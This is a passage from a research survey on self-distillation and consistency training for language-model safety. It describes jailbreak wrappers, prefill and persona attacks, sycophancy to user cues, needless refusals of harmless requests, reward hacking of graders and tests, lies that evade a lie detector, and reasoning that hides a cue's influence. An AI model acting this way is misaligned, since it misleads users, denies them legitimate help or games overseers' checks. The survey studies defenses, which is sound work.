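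OPSA held up best against attacks that write the first words of a harmful answer for the model. On two of the five models, none of these attacks succeeded. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that the instructed and uninstructed models differed most in the first ten tokens of an answer. Against an attacker that revises its prompt in response to the model's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Low average success rates can also be misleading. On Qwen3-8B, human-written jailbreaks succeeded in only 0.7 percent of attempts, but at least one of them worked for 61.6 percent of the harmful tasks.

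Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, found two weaknesses in this kind of training. First, when they had the teacher finish answers that the student had begun, the teacher brought the answer back to safety less often the longer the unsafe beginning was, so its corrections late in a long answer were unreliable. Second, about 8 percent of tokens accounted for 80 percent of the total divergence, and they classified 71 percent of those tokens as unrelated to safety, reflecting changes of wording that the instruction had caused.

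Their remedy limits training in two ways. The student's answers stop at 128 tokens until the teacher can rescue longer ones at least 75 percent of the time. The loss then counts only positions where the change from the student's most likely word to the teacher's is on a prepared list of safety-related changes, such as from "make" to "check". On Qwen3-1.7B, this left about 7 training tokens per answer, compared with about 800 for OPSA. The trained model resisted 91.2 percent of harmful requests, compared with 88.7 percent for OPSA, 79.5 percent for ThinkSafe and 54.4 percent before training. Its average reasoning score was 61.7, compared with 59.9 for OPSA, 60.3 for ThinkSafe and 62.8 before training.

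A further experiment suggests that safety and style are less cleanly separated than the filter implies. Liu and colleagues trained a model only at positions where the teacher and student had the same most likely word but gave it different probabilities, a difference that a developer would miss by looking only at the most likely words. Resistance to harmful requests still rose from 54 to 79 percent.

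The two teams report conflicting results on needless refusals. Fu and colleagues report fewer with OPSA than with ThinkSafe on four of five models. Liu and colleagues ran both methods themselves and found more with OPSA on all three models in their main comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, refused 12.6 percent of harmless requests when trained with OPSA and 4.2 percent when trained with ThinkSafe. With EOPSA it refused 14.6 percent, so EOPSA's higher safety score on that model came with more needless refusals.

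### Putting the prompt back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that a model that has absorbed a prompt often does worse when it sees the prompt again, though the prompt should make no difference by then. Before distillation, Llama-3.2-3B answered 60.0 percent of medical questions correctly without a prompt and 73.2 percent with one. After on-policy distillation, it answered 74.8 percent correctly without the prompt but only 65.3 percent with it. With the prompt, it missed 15.7 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

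The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and task. In eight of them, restoring the prompt both lowered accuracy and made many correct answers wrong. In some others the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it. The highest reported rate of successes turning into failures, 41.2 percent on Frozen Lake, is partly noise. Each game ran once per condition with random sampling, so a second run without the prompt would also have turned some wins into losses. The medical and hate-speech tests give cleaner evidence because they used no random sampling.

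The loss explains why this can happen. It compares the unprompted student with the prompted teacher and never evaluates the prompted student, whose behavior shifts as a side effect of changes to the shared weights. Wang and colleagues add a term to control it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} + \beta\, D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term, and the algorithm treats the unprompted answer as fixed, so training changes only the prompted behavior. This is a form of consistency training, since it rewards agreement between the model's answers to two versions of the input. It reduced the share of overturned answers in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, the share fell from 15.7 to 1.6 percent.

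Agreement also hurts performance where the prompt is still useful. In one version of Frozen Lake with a larger teacher, the distilled student won 86.5 percent of games with the prompt and 73.4 percent without it. The extra term lowered the win rate with the prompt to 70.1 percent. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not replicate.

Developers may miss problems if they test a model only with a prompt or only without it. A model trained to follow a safety prompt even when it is absent may pass every test without the prompt but behave differently for a customer who still includes it.

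### Confidence without the knowledge behind it

A system prompt stays the same from question to question, so a student can in principle learn all of its effects. A worked solution changes with each question and gives the teacher facts that the student still has to work out. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines what the student learns from such a teacher.

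The experiment used 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved at most half the time. Its rough measure of doubt was how often the model used any of ten words, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The model used 182.5 of these words per answer without help, and 8.8 with the full solution in its prompt. Much of the drop came from shorter answers, which shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, but the count per thousand tokens also fell, from 14 to under 5. When the prompt contained only the solution's short final write-up, without the long reasoning that led to it, the model still used 159.8 doubt words, so the effect evidently depends on how much of the reasoning the teacher's context provides.

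Kim and colleagues then trained the same model on 800 correct answers of each kind. On AIME 2024, a hard high-school mathematics competition, the model scored 54.8 percent before training. It scored 51.0 percent after training on answers it had written unaided and 20.2 percent after training on answers it had written with access to the solution. On MATH-500, an easier set, the corresponding scores were 92.2, 90.9 and 65.5 percent. All the training answers were correct, so a filter for correctness would not have removed any of them.

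The student had learned to write as if it already had the answer, so it skipped the checks that would have caught its mistakes. On-policy training had the same effect. AIME scores were about 40 percent lower when the teacher had full solutions, and answers shortened even more when the teacher's weights slowly followed the student's.

The shorter answers alone might have caused the damage. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones, and added a penalty for the ten doubt words. Accuracy fell in a similar way, though by less. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline, but the penalty also shortened the answers, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length.

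Earlier work found that self-distillation improved accuracy in chemistry even as it reduced the model's use of doubt words. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the repetitive questions in the chemistry set, which had only six main types. When they used self-distillation to train on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, the model quickly learned to solve those problems with much shorter answers but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

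When the model stops expressing doubt, its remaining mistakes also become harder to notice. A reader, or a program that monitors the model's reasoning, can use a "maybe" to find a weak step. Kim and colleagues warn that this kind of training could lead models to state wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

### When one correct answer displaces another

A common version of on-policy self-distillation samples a group of answers, picks one that a checker has marked correct, and shows it to the teacher as a demonstration. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, showed that when a question has several correct answers, as many do, this method can favor one over another only because the model was already more likely to produce it.

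Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model and $d$ a demonstration. The pointwise mutual information

$$i(y; d \mid x) = \ln\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, d)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

is positive if the demonstration makes answer $y$ more likely and negative if it makes $y$ less likely. Suppose training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, d))\big] + \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)),$$

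where the second term keeps the student near its starting point. The definition of $i$ lets us replace $\ln \pi_0(y \mid x, d)$ with $\ln \pi_0(y \mid x) + i(y; d \mid x)$, which turns the objective into

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[(1+\beta)\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \mathbb{E}_d\, i(y; d \mid x)\right].$$

Up to a factor of $1+\beta$ and a constant, this is the divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted version of $\pi_0$. It is smallest when the two are equal, so the best student is

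$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_d\, i(y; d \mid x)}{1+\beta}\right).$$

In reinforcement learning with a similar penalty, a reward $R(y)$ replaces the mutual information. Two correct answers get the same reward, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change. In self-distillation, the answer that resembles the demonstrations becomes more likely relative to the other.

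Imagine a question with two correct answers, A and B, which the model gives 60 and 40 percent of the time. The demonstrations come from its own answers, so they show A 60 percent of the time as well. Assume that seeing either answer multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 4. The average mutual information of A then exceeds that of B by

$$0.6 \ln 4 - 0.4 \ln 4 \approx 0.28.$$

With $\beta = 0$, the odds for A rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{0.28} \approx 2$, and its share rises from 60 to about 66 percent. Both answers are correct, so the checker does not penalize this shift. Reinforcement learning at its optimum would have left the split at 60 to 40. If the student then supplied the next demonstrations, A would have an even larger advantage.

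Balanced demonstrations remove the tilt only if the teacher responds equally strongly to both answers. Suppose half the demonstrations show A and half show B, but seeing A multiplies A's odds by 4, while seeing the less familiar B multiplies B's odds by only 2. The average difference is then $0.5\ln 4 - 0.5\ln 2 \approx 0.35$, and A's share rises to 68 percent. Something like this may explain why diverse demonstrations from outside didn't help when Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained small models to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. The students used few kinds of route however varied the demonstrations were.

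On science questions, the effect appears when comparing accuracy on one try with accuracy over several. With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation answered 69.1 percent of questions correctly on the first try, against 62.0 percent for GRPO. Given 16 tries per question, GRPO found a correct answer for 84.0 percent and self-distillation for 75.5 percent. With Qwen3-8B, first-try accuracy was about equal, but GRPO led 83.6 to 78.7 percent with 16 tries. Materials science was an exception with Olmo, as self-distillation also led there with 16 tries.

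The theory assumes a frozen teacher, but the experiments mostly used a teacher whose weights followed the student's, so the formula describes only part of what happened. The common check of measuring how random a model is from word to word can also miss the loss of variety. On the science questions, the self-distilled models were more random by this measure than the GRPO models, even though their answers covered fewer solutions.

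By the same mathematics, this training could also amplify a bias. If a model prefers one of two defensible recommendations and a checker accepts both, training can strengthen the preference without ever rewarding a wrong answer, so accuracy scores would not reveal the change.

### What the teacher should see

Both faults come from the information the teacher is given, so several groups have tried giving it different information. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) asked whether the teacher needs the solution. A worked solution in the prompt reveals the answer, but it also changes how the model writes. To separate these effects, they showed the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and told it that the example was not a hint.

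Students whose teacher was given an unrelated solution did as well as or better than those whose teacher was given the right one. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 28.5 percent before training, 45.0 percent after training with the right solution, and 55.8 percent after training with an unrelated one. Across three models and three competitions, the unrelated solution gave the highest average in eight of nine cases. It also raised Qwen3-8B's chance of solving a problem at least once in 12 tries from 58 to 80 percent, so a gain in accuracy need not reduce variety. On the smallest model, that chance fell slightly.

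The type of example still mattered. Worked physics problems lowered accuracy sharply and made many answers repeat themselves endlessly. On Qwen3-4B, training with a teacher that saw only the final answer lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 23.2 to 18.7 percent. Much of what a student learns from a solution therefore seems to be a way of working through problems, which it can use even without that solution.

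In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the right solution the teacher received. A larger model condensed each solution into a named strategy, a general way to frame the problem, or just its category. The scores below are averages over three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher's context | Average length in tokens | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student |
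|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer only | – | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The smallest student did best with full solutions, and the larger ones did slightly better with short hints. Full solutions changed the teacher's probabilities the most in every case, so a bigger difference between teacher and student doesn't guarantee better teaching. Most of the differences in score are small, and each score comes from the best checkpoint for that competition. In repeated runs, the two larger models still scored higher on average with the framing or the category than with the full solution.

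Full solutions helped every student in Tian and colleagues' study but hurt the students in Kim and colleagues' study. The studies used different losses, and Tian and colleagues had the teacher score answers in a mode meant for long reasoning, while the student answered with that mode off. A teacher in that mode may keep some of the hesitation that Kim's teachers lost, but neither study tests this explanation.

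Yu and colleagues replaced the solutions with one short instruction for all questions. Their models translated English statements into formal logic, which a program then used to decide whether a conclusion followed. Before training, the student mistranslated "either… or" as a plain "or" in 31 percent of its attempts on one dataset. To correct this mistake, they instructed the teacher to use the exclusive-or symbol.

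On datasets the student had not trained on, such instructions beat the correct translations as privileged context in seven of eight experiments, by 4 to 17 points. Results on the training datasets were about equal. The teachers were larger than the students, so the result may not carry over fully to self-distillation. But the likely reason applies to any teacher. The student can learn to follow a rule about "either… or", which holds for every question, while the correct translation of one sentence is of little use for the next.

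## Counterfactual targets: answering as if a misleading cue were absent

In context distillation and on-policy self-distillation, the teacher's input includes information that the student's input lacks. Consistency training with counterfactual targets instead adds text, such as a user's mistaken guess, to the student's input and trains the student to give the answer the model gives without that text.

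### Ignoring a suggested answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed the method for models that reason in writing before they answer. One of their multiple-choice questions asked about the effect of an oil spill on plants. Without a cue, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo argued for answer A because oil reduces the supply of nutrients. When a cue in the prompt favored B, the model argued that oil can break down and add nutrients, and it didn't mention the cue. Each argument sounds sensible by itself, so someone who read only the second couldn't tell that the prompt had influenced it.

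For a question like this, the training works as follows.

1. The model answers the clean question, with its reasoning written out. Say it chooses A.
2. The developer adds a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tuning makes the clean answer, including the reasoning for A, more probable after the question with the cue.

If $x$ is the clean question, $\tilde{x}$ the question with the cue, and $y$ an answer sampled from the starting model $\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$, the loss is

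$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it doesn't require knowing whether A is right. It is the output-level form of consistency training because it matches what the model writes.

The option suggested in the user's cue was chosen at random during training, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggests, and the cue would still have affected its answer.

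To measure a cue's influence, Chua and colleagues defined the biased-reasoning rate. For a wrong option $s$ that the cue favors,

$$\text{BRR} = P(\text{answer} = s \mid \tilde{x}) - P(\text{answer} = s \mid x).$$

A model that chooses $s$ 30 percent of the time with the cue and 10 percent without it has a rate of 20 percentage points. The subtraction removes the mistakes the model would have made without the cue.

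The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples in which a user suggested an answer, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. They tested it with nine kinds of bias, on a suite of seven question-answering tasks that kept training and test questions apart. A control model got the same amount of training on its own clean answers to clean questions. The table gives biased-reasoning rates for a selection of the biases. (For "Are you sure?" and for answer order, the rate is how often the model changed its answer.)

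| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt includes an example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
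| Two answers swap places | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Training cut biased reasoning by 86 percent for the cue it used and by 37 percent on average for the other eight. Some of the reduction came simply from further training on the model's own answers. Measured against the control for this effect, the reductions are about 81 and 29 percent.

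The model had apparently learned to disregard certain kinds of remark, because training helped least in two cases where the bias works differently. In one, the prompt contains an argument, which Chua and colleagues think leads the model to copy faulty steps rather than drawing it toward a named option. In the other, two answers swap places, so there is no cue text to ignore. The trained model was also no more consistent than before when the researchers reworded questions without changing their meaning. Varied training examples worked better. When the researchers used a single wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on the other biases was only 20 percent.

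The method can reduce biased reasoning that checking the reasoning would miss. Before training, 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's answers on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, contained biased reasoning that was internally consistent and supported the wrong conclusion. A person grading those answers one at a time might well have approved them. Training lowered the share to 15.1 percent.

### Matching what happens inside the model

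A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers update in turn. Irpan and colleagues tested whether they could remove a cue's influence by changing these activations. While the small open model Gemma 2 2B read a question with a suggested wrong answer, they overwrote its activations with ones recorded on the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without this change. Overwriting the activations at a single layer raised the figure to only 65 percent.

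This technique, called activation patching, requires a clean copy of every prompt, which a developer doesn't have once people are using the model. Irpan and colleagues therefore trained models to produce the clean activations themselves. Let $h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Activation-level consistency training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,\ell,t}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\big\|^2\Big],$$

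where the clean activations come from the frozen starting model. The average runs over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every token position was unstable. The loss involves only prompts, so the model never practices writing an answer.

Output-level and activation-level training reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 3 27B avoided a suggested wrong answer 67.8 percent of the time before training, 79.5 percent after output-level training and 80.1 percent after activation-level training. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0 percent, so it had less room to improve, and reached 89.2 and 86.7 percent, respectively. Its accuracy on clean MMLU questions fell from 90.3 percent to 89.1 and 87.8 percent.

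Training on old targets did far more damage. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on clean answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier study, Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4 percent, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before training.

### Jailbreaks and the cost in refusals

For jailbreaks, the clean context is the forbidden request on its own, and the cue is the role-play or other text wrapped around it. Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused on their own but answered when wrapped. This left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest are sets of harmful requests, and the last column averages the results on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

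| Training | Successful attacks, ClearHarm | Successful attacks, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 93.8% |
| Output-level | 2.9% | 8.4% | 75.5% |
| Activation-level | 52.2% | 24.0% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.2% | 13.9% | about 85% |

Output-level training nearly stopped the ClearHarm attacks, but the model then refused about one in four harmless requests, up from one in sixteen. Activation-level training caused fewer refusals of harmless requests but stopped fewer attacks. Training on refusals from the older model fell between the two on both measures.

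The harmless requests are deliberately difficult and number only 191, so these figures are weak evidence about refusals in everyday use. Still, the side effect is unsurprising, because every training target was a refusal. A model can fit such data by ignoring the wrapper and judging the request underneath, or by refusing whenever it sees something like a wrapper, and nothing in the data favors the first solution. In the sycophancy experiments of Chua and colleagues, the random cues ruled out the corresponding shortcut. Wrapping harmless requests in the same role-plays, with the model's ordinary helpful answers as targets, might rule out the shortcut here. Irpan and colleagues left such data out to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding harmless examples would reduce the needless refusals.

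### Correcting the student's own answers

Both experiments with output-level training used fixed targets. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used on-policy training instead, with a frozen teacher that was given only the clean question.

Across three models, an average of 15.4 percent of answers adopted a user's wrong suggestion before training, compared with 11.2 percent after training on fixed targets and 8.1 percent after on-policy training. In one example, a question about how inflation affects saving included the line "THE ANSWER IS C". The model trained on fixed targets wrote an argument for C, while the on-policy model reasoned to the correct answer, D.

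The two methods differed more in their side effects. Sycophancy training with fixed targets lowered the open model gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training lowered them by no more than about 7. After jailbreak training with fixed targets, the same model scored below 10 percent on all three. Chua and colleagues had found almost no loss of ability in GPT-3.5, so the damage isn't inevitable, but developers can't assume that training a model on its own answers is harmless.

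Another revision changes how much of the answer has to match. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, point out that a clean answer never mentions the cue, so copying it also teaches the model not to mention the cue. In their experiments, output-level training made models less likely to mention a cue even in answers where they had followed it. Their alternative compares only how often a chosen behavior occurs. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it, and a classifier marks each answer with $T = 1$ if it picks the suggested option and $T = 0$ otherwise. If $p$ is the average of $T$ with the cue and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the average without it, each answer to the question with the cue earns the reward

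$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p).$$

Suppose the model picks the suggested option 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. An answer that follows the suggestion gets a reward of $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and one that doesn't gets $0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.14$. When the two rates are equal, all rewards are zero. The reward does not depend on the wording or on whether the reasoning mentions the user's opinion.

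Imran and colleagues trained two models with one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and output-level training were equally effective at reducing the influence of the new cues. On gpt-oss-20b, only rate matching reduced it, because output-level training made the model much more likely to defend a wrong answer that the researchers had placed in its earlier turn. Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for output-level training, but it required 256 sampled answers per question.

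Rate matching also doesn't require a clean prompt, because the reference can be an average over several versions of a question. This should allow training against sensitivity to answer order, which Chua and colleagues couldn't do. However, Imran and colleagues tested only cues they could remove.

### Other parts of the model, other kinds of failure

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) tests two more places to enforce agreement. Transformer language models alternate between attention, in which each token draws information from earlier ones, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. One method matches the attention weights, measuring their difference with a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The other matches the activations inside the feed-forward layers, measuring the angle between them.

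The researchers also applied consistency training to four failures besides sycophancy and jailbreaks:

- **Adopted personas.** Harmless biographical facts about a figure such as Hitler pile up in the prompt until the model answers as that person.
- **Prefill attacks.** An attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from there.
- **Frustration.** After a user has rejected answer after answer, Gemma models produce text that resembles distress.
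- **Conditional misalignment.** A model trained with inoculation prompting misbehaves when the training prompt returns.

The next table covers the first three of these failures as well as sycophancy and jailbreaks. The last column gives the range across the internal methods that the researchers tested on each.

| Failure | What the clean context leaves out | Untrained | Output-level | Internal methods |
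|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased reasoning, relative to the start | The misleading cue | 100% | 78% | 2–19% |
| Successful jailbreaks, ClearHarm | The wrapper | 35% | 36% | 27–37% |
| Adopting a harmful persona | The biographical facts | 93% | 0% | 0–49% |
| Extra compliance after a prefill, Llama 3.1 8B | The planted opening | 52% | 0% | 46–50% |
| High distress after 20 rejections | The rejected attempts | 62% | 0% | 85–90% |

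The internal methods failed on prefill attacks because a model reads from left to right, so the planted opening can't affect the prompt tokens before it. The activations of those tokens are identical with and without the opening, and a loss that compares them gives no training signal. In the frustration experiment, the conversation contained many turns of rejected answers that the clean prompt lacked, so most of the activations had no proper counterpart. Training to match them anyway made the distress more common than before.

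Output-level training succeeded in both cases because it specifies the answer directly. Its poor results in the first two rows are harder to interpret, since Irpan and colleagues had used the same method to cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on a different model from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. Gautam and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and their filter left between 65 and 175 jailbreak prompts per model, so light training may explain much of the gap. Some failures are also not visible in the averages. Qwen3-4B initially resisted nearly all jailbreaks, but training it to match attention weights raised the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 6 to 27 percent.

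The methods worked much less well on opinions than on suggested answers. When users described their own views and asked what the model thought, the models sided with the user 90 percent of the time before training, where 50 percent would mean no influence. After training, the averages for the four methods were between 78 and 84 percent, even for methods that had nearly eliminated biased reasoning on multiple-choice questions. A developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would greatly overestimate the improvement.

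Training against one failure sometimes changed the response to another. After output-level training against frustration, Gemma 3 27B's alignment score fell from 78 to 48 out of 100 when biographical facts about a violent figure followed the question instead of preceding it. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay cooperative under pressure and applied this to a prompt that called for resistance. They also report that the same training made jailbreaks more successful, but the paper describes a rise from 49 to 87 percent as the rate of successful attacks in one place and the rate of refusals in another.

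### When the clean answer is wrong

All of these methods copy the clean answer even when it is bad. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data to keep bad answers from becoming targets, but the filter doesn't correct those answers. If a model gives instructions for a dangerous procedure when asked directly, the filter drops that request, and the trained model may keep answering it.

The sycophancy experiments had no comparable protection. Chua and colleagues did not check the targets against correct answers, so that the method would also work on questions nobody can grade. GPT-3.5 answered 62.9 percent of the clean test questions correctly. If the training questions were about as hard, more than a third of the targets were wrong. Accuracy on clean questions after training was 61.5 percent, about the same as the control's 61.1 percent, so training on these targets apparently neither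 increased nor reduced the model's errors.

The biased-reasoning rate can't detect this kind of inheritance, because it subtracts the model's error rate without the cue. Suppose a model picks the wrong option B 30 percent of the time on the clean question and 50 percent of the time when a user suggests B. Its biased-reasoning rate is 20 points. If training lowers the error rate with the cue to 30 percent, the biased-reasoning rate falls to zero, though the model still makes the mistake 30 percent of the time. The rate would also fall to zero if training instead raised the error rate on the clean question to 50 percent, which would be amplification. The biased-reasoning rate therefore has to be reported with accuracy on clean questions. Han and colleagues report that this accuracy was essentially unchanged in their models, so the improvement came from the cue having less influence.

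Bias is harder to correct on questions that have no answer key. If a model recommends one political party's position whether or not the user mentions a party, its two answers agree, and consistency training has nothing to correct. Africa and Mani argue that whether such training raises or lowers the rate of an existing fault is an empirical question, and they tested it on models with planted faults.

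### When the cue matters

The methods also assume that the cue shouldn't affect the answer. In a summary of their work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say, for example, that a model shouldn't change a correct answer because a user mentions that a Harvard professor would prefer a different one. But the model's answer isn't certain to be correct, and a professor's opinion is evidence.

How much evidence it is depends on how reliable the source is. Take a model that gives C a probability of 70 percent and B 20 percent on a question with four options. The user suggests B. If the user is guessing at random, the suggestion carries no information, and the model should stay with C. If the user is right 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the suggestion is $0.9 / (0.1/3) = 27$ times as likely when B is right as when C is. The odds for B over C become

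$$\frac{0.2}{0.7} \times 27 \approx 7.7,$$

and the model should switch to B. A counterfactual target treats both users as if they were guessing.

Ignoring the suggestion is correct within the training data, because Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random and it carried no information. Real users are right more often than chance, and Seo and colleagues found that every model they tested was most accurate when the user offered the right answer. Consistency training gives up some of that benefit. The biased-reasoning rate doesn't measure this loss, because it covers only wrong suggestions. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, covers both cases by separately measuring how often a model that was right gives in to a wrong suggestion and how often a model that was wrong benefits from a right one. A model that ignores users completely would score perfectly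 on the first measure and zero on the second.

One argument for the training is that current models seem to weigh suggestions badly. Yao and colleagues cite research in which a plain statement of opinion reliably produced sycophancy, while a claim of expertise made almost no difference. A careful reader would give little weight to a bare opinion and more to a qualified one. Ignoring all suggestions may well be an improvement for a model that can't tell the two apart, but weighing them properly would be much better.

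Other information about the user affects which answer is right. Suppose someone asks how to invest their savings and adds that they could tolerate losing half of the money, or that they retire next year. The clean question omits these facts, so its answer is general advice, perhaps a balanced mix of shares and bonds. Training a model to give that answer in all three cases would make it more consistent but less useful. A nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a drug may also need more detail than the clean answer offers. But people commonly claim to be nurses to disguise dangerous requests, and comparing two prompts can't show how far to trust the claim, so the developer has to decide.

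Some results suggest that models learn to ignore more than their developers intended. Chua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on tasks in which the correct response repeats a mistake the user made, and accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent after training. In the persona experiment, output-level training on facts about Hitler stopped the model from taking on any of the 44 personas, including Einstein and Marie Curie. That helps when a persona is used as an attack, but it would also prevent harmless uses, such as a teacher having students interview a simulated scientist. Irpan and colleagues found little sign of such damage, but they note that their tests were not exhaustive and that the training may have made models less attentive to detail.

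A developer can limit the problem by choosing what has to stay the same. A user's politics shouldn't change a model's account of what a law says, but they may reasonably change which objections the model discusses. Rate matching allows this distinction in principle, because the developer could reward equal accuracy about the law and let the rest of the answer vary, whereas copying the whole clean answer fixes all of it. When information such as a user's tolerance for risk should change the answer, the training data would need examples of that change, and the clean prompt can't supply the targets.

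## Training under a worse prompt than the one that produced the answer

Reward hacking often has no cue in the prompt that a developer could delete, so recontextualization uses two contrasting instructions. The model answers under an instruction that discourages reward hacking, then trains on that answer under an instruction that permits or requests hacking.

### Recontextualization

Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, developed the method for reinforcement learning. To keep a flawed reward from teaching a model to lie, for example, training repeats these steps:

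1. The developer adds "Be honest to the user" to a question, and the model answers.
2. The usual reward function scores the answer.
3. The developer replaces the added instruction with "lie to the user".
4. The training algorithm updates the model as if it had written the answer under the new instruction.

Either the prompt used to generate the answer or the one used for training can be neutral, as long as the training prompt is more permissive of bad behavior. Training on good answers then teaches the model to behave well even under a prompt that encourages bad behavior. If a bad answer earns reward, it is reinforced only under a prompt that allowed it.

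Let $c_{\text{target}}$ be the instruction under which the model answers question $x$, and $c_{\text{train}}$ the one under which it trains. The model samples $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c_{\text{target}})$, and training changes $\theta$ in the direction

$$A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_{\text{train}}),$$

where $A(y)$ is positive for answers that scored better than others and negative for those that scored worse. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same instruction in both places. Context distillation on finished answers sets $A(y) = 1$ and leaves $c_{\text{train}}$ empty. Recontextualization allows any change between the two instructions, so context distillation is a special case of it.

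In the first experiment, users asked for a piece of writing and said it would be graded by a crude measure, such as a keyword count. The researchers sampled 50 answers per request from GPT-4.1-mini, kept the one that a judge model scored highest on that measure, and fine-tuned the model on it. Ordinary training on these answers increased gaming of the measure. When the training prompt told the model to overfit its response to the grading criteria, gaming fell below its starting level. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming even when that prompt discouraged it, so the reduction depended on the difference between the two prompts. Requesting gaming during sampling and removing the request for training strongly increased gaming.

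The second experiment used programming problems with three visible tests, the first of which was wrong. The best results came from sampling with a prompt to write general solutions, then training with a prompt to do anything to pass the tests. Behavior improved even when the researchers trained on a single sample per problem without selecting by reward, so part of the benefit comes from self-imitation alone.

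The third experiment is harder to interpret. Its training data was labeled by a lie detector that caught 70 percent of lies. Truthful answers scored 1, lies it caught scored −1 and lies it missed scored 2. A lie chosen at random would average −0.1, so lying earns more than telling the truth only if the model learns which lies the detector misses. Recontextualized versions of Llama-3.1-8B lied less than ordinarily trained ones and earned more reward when lies were scored as zero. But the team later found that its training algorithm had ignored many answers when the two instructions differed, which limited how much the model changed. Random training instructions also worked about as well, so the result is weak evidence that the content of the instruction matters.

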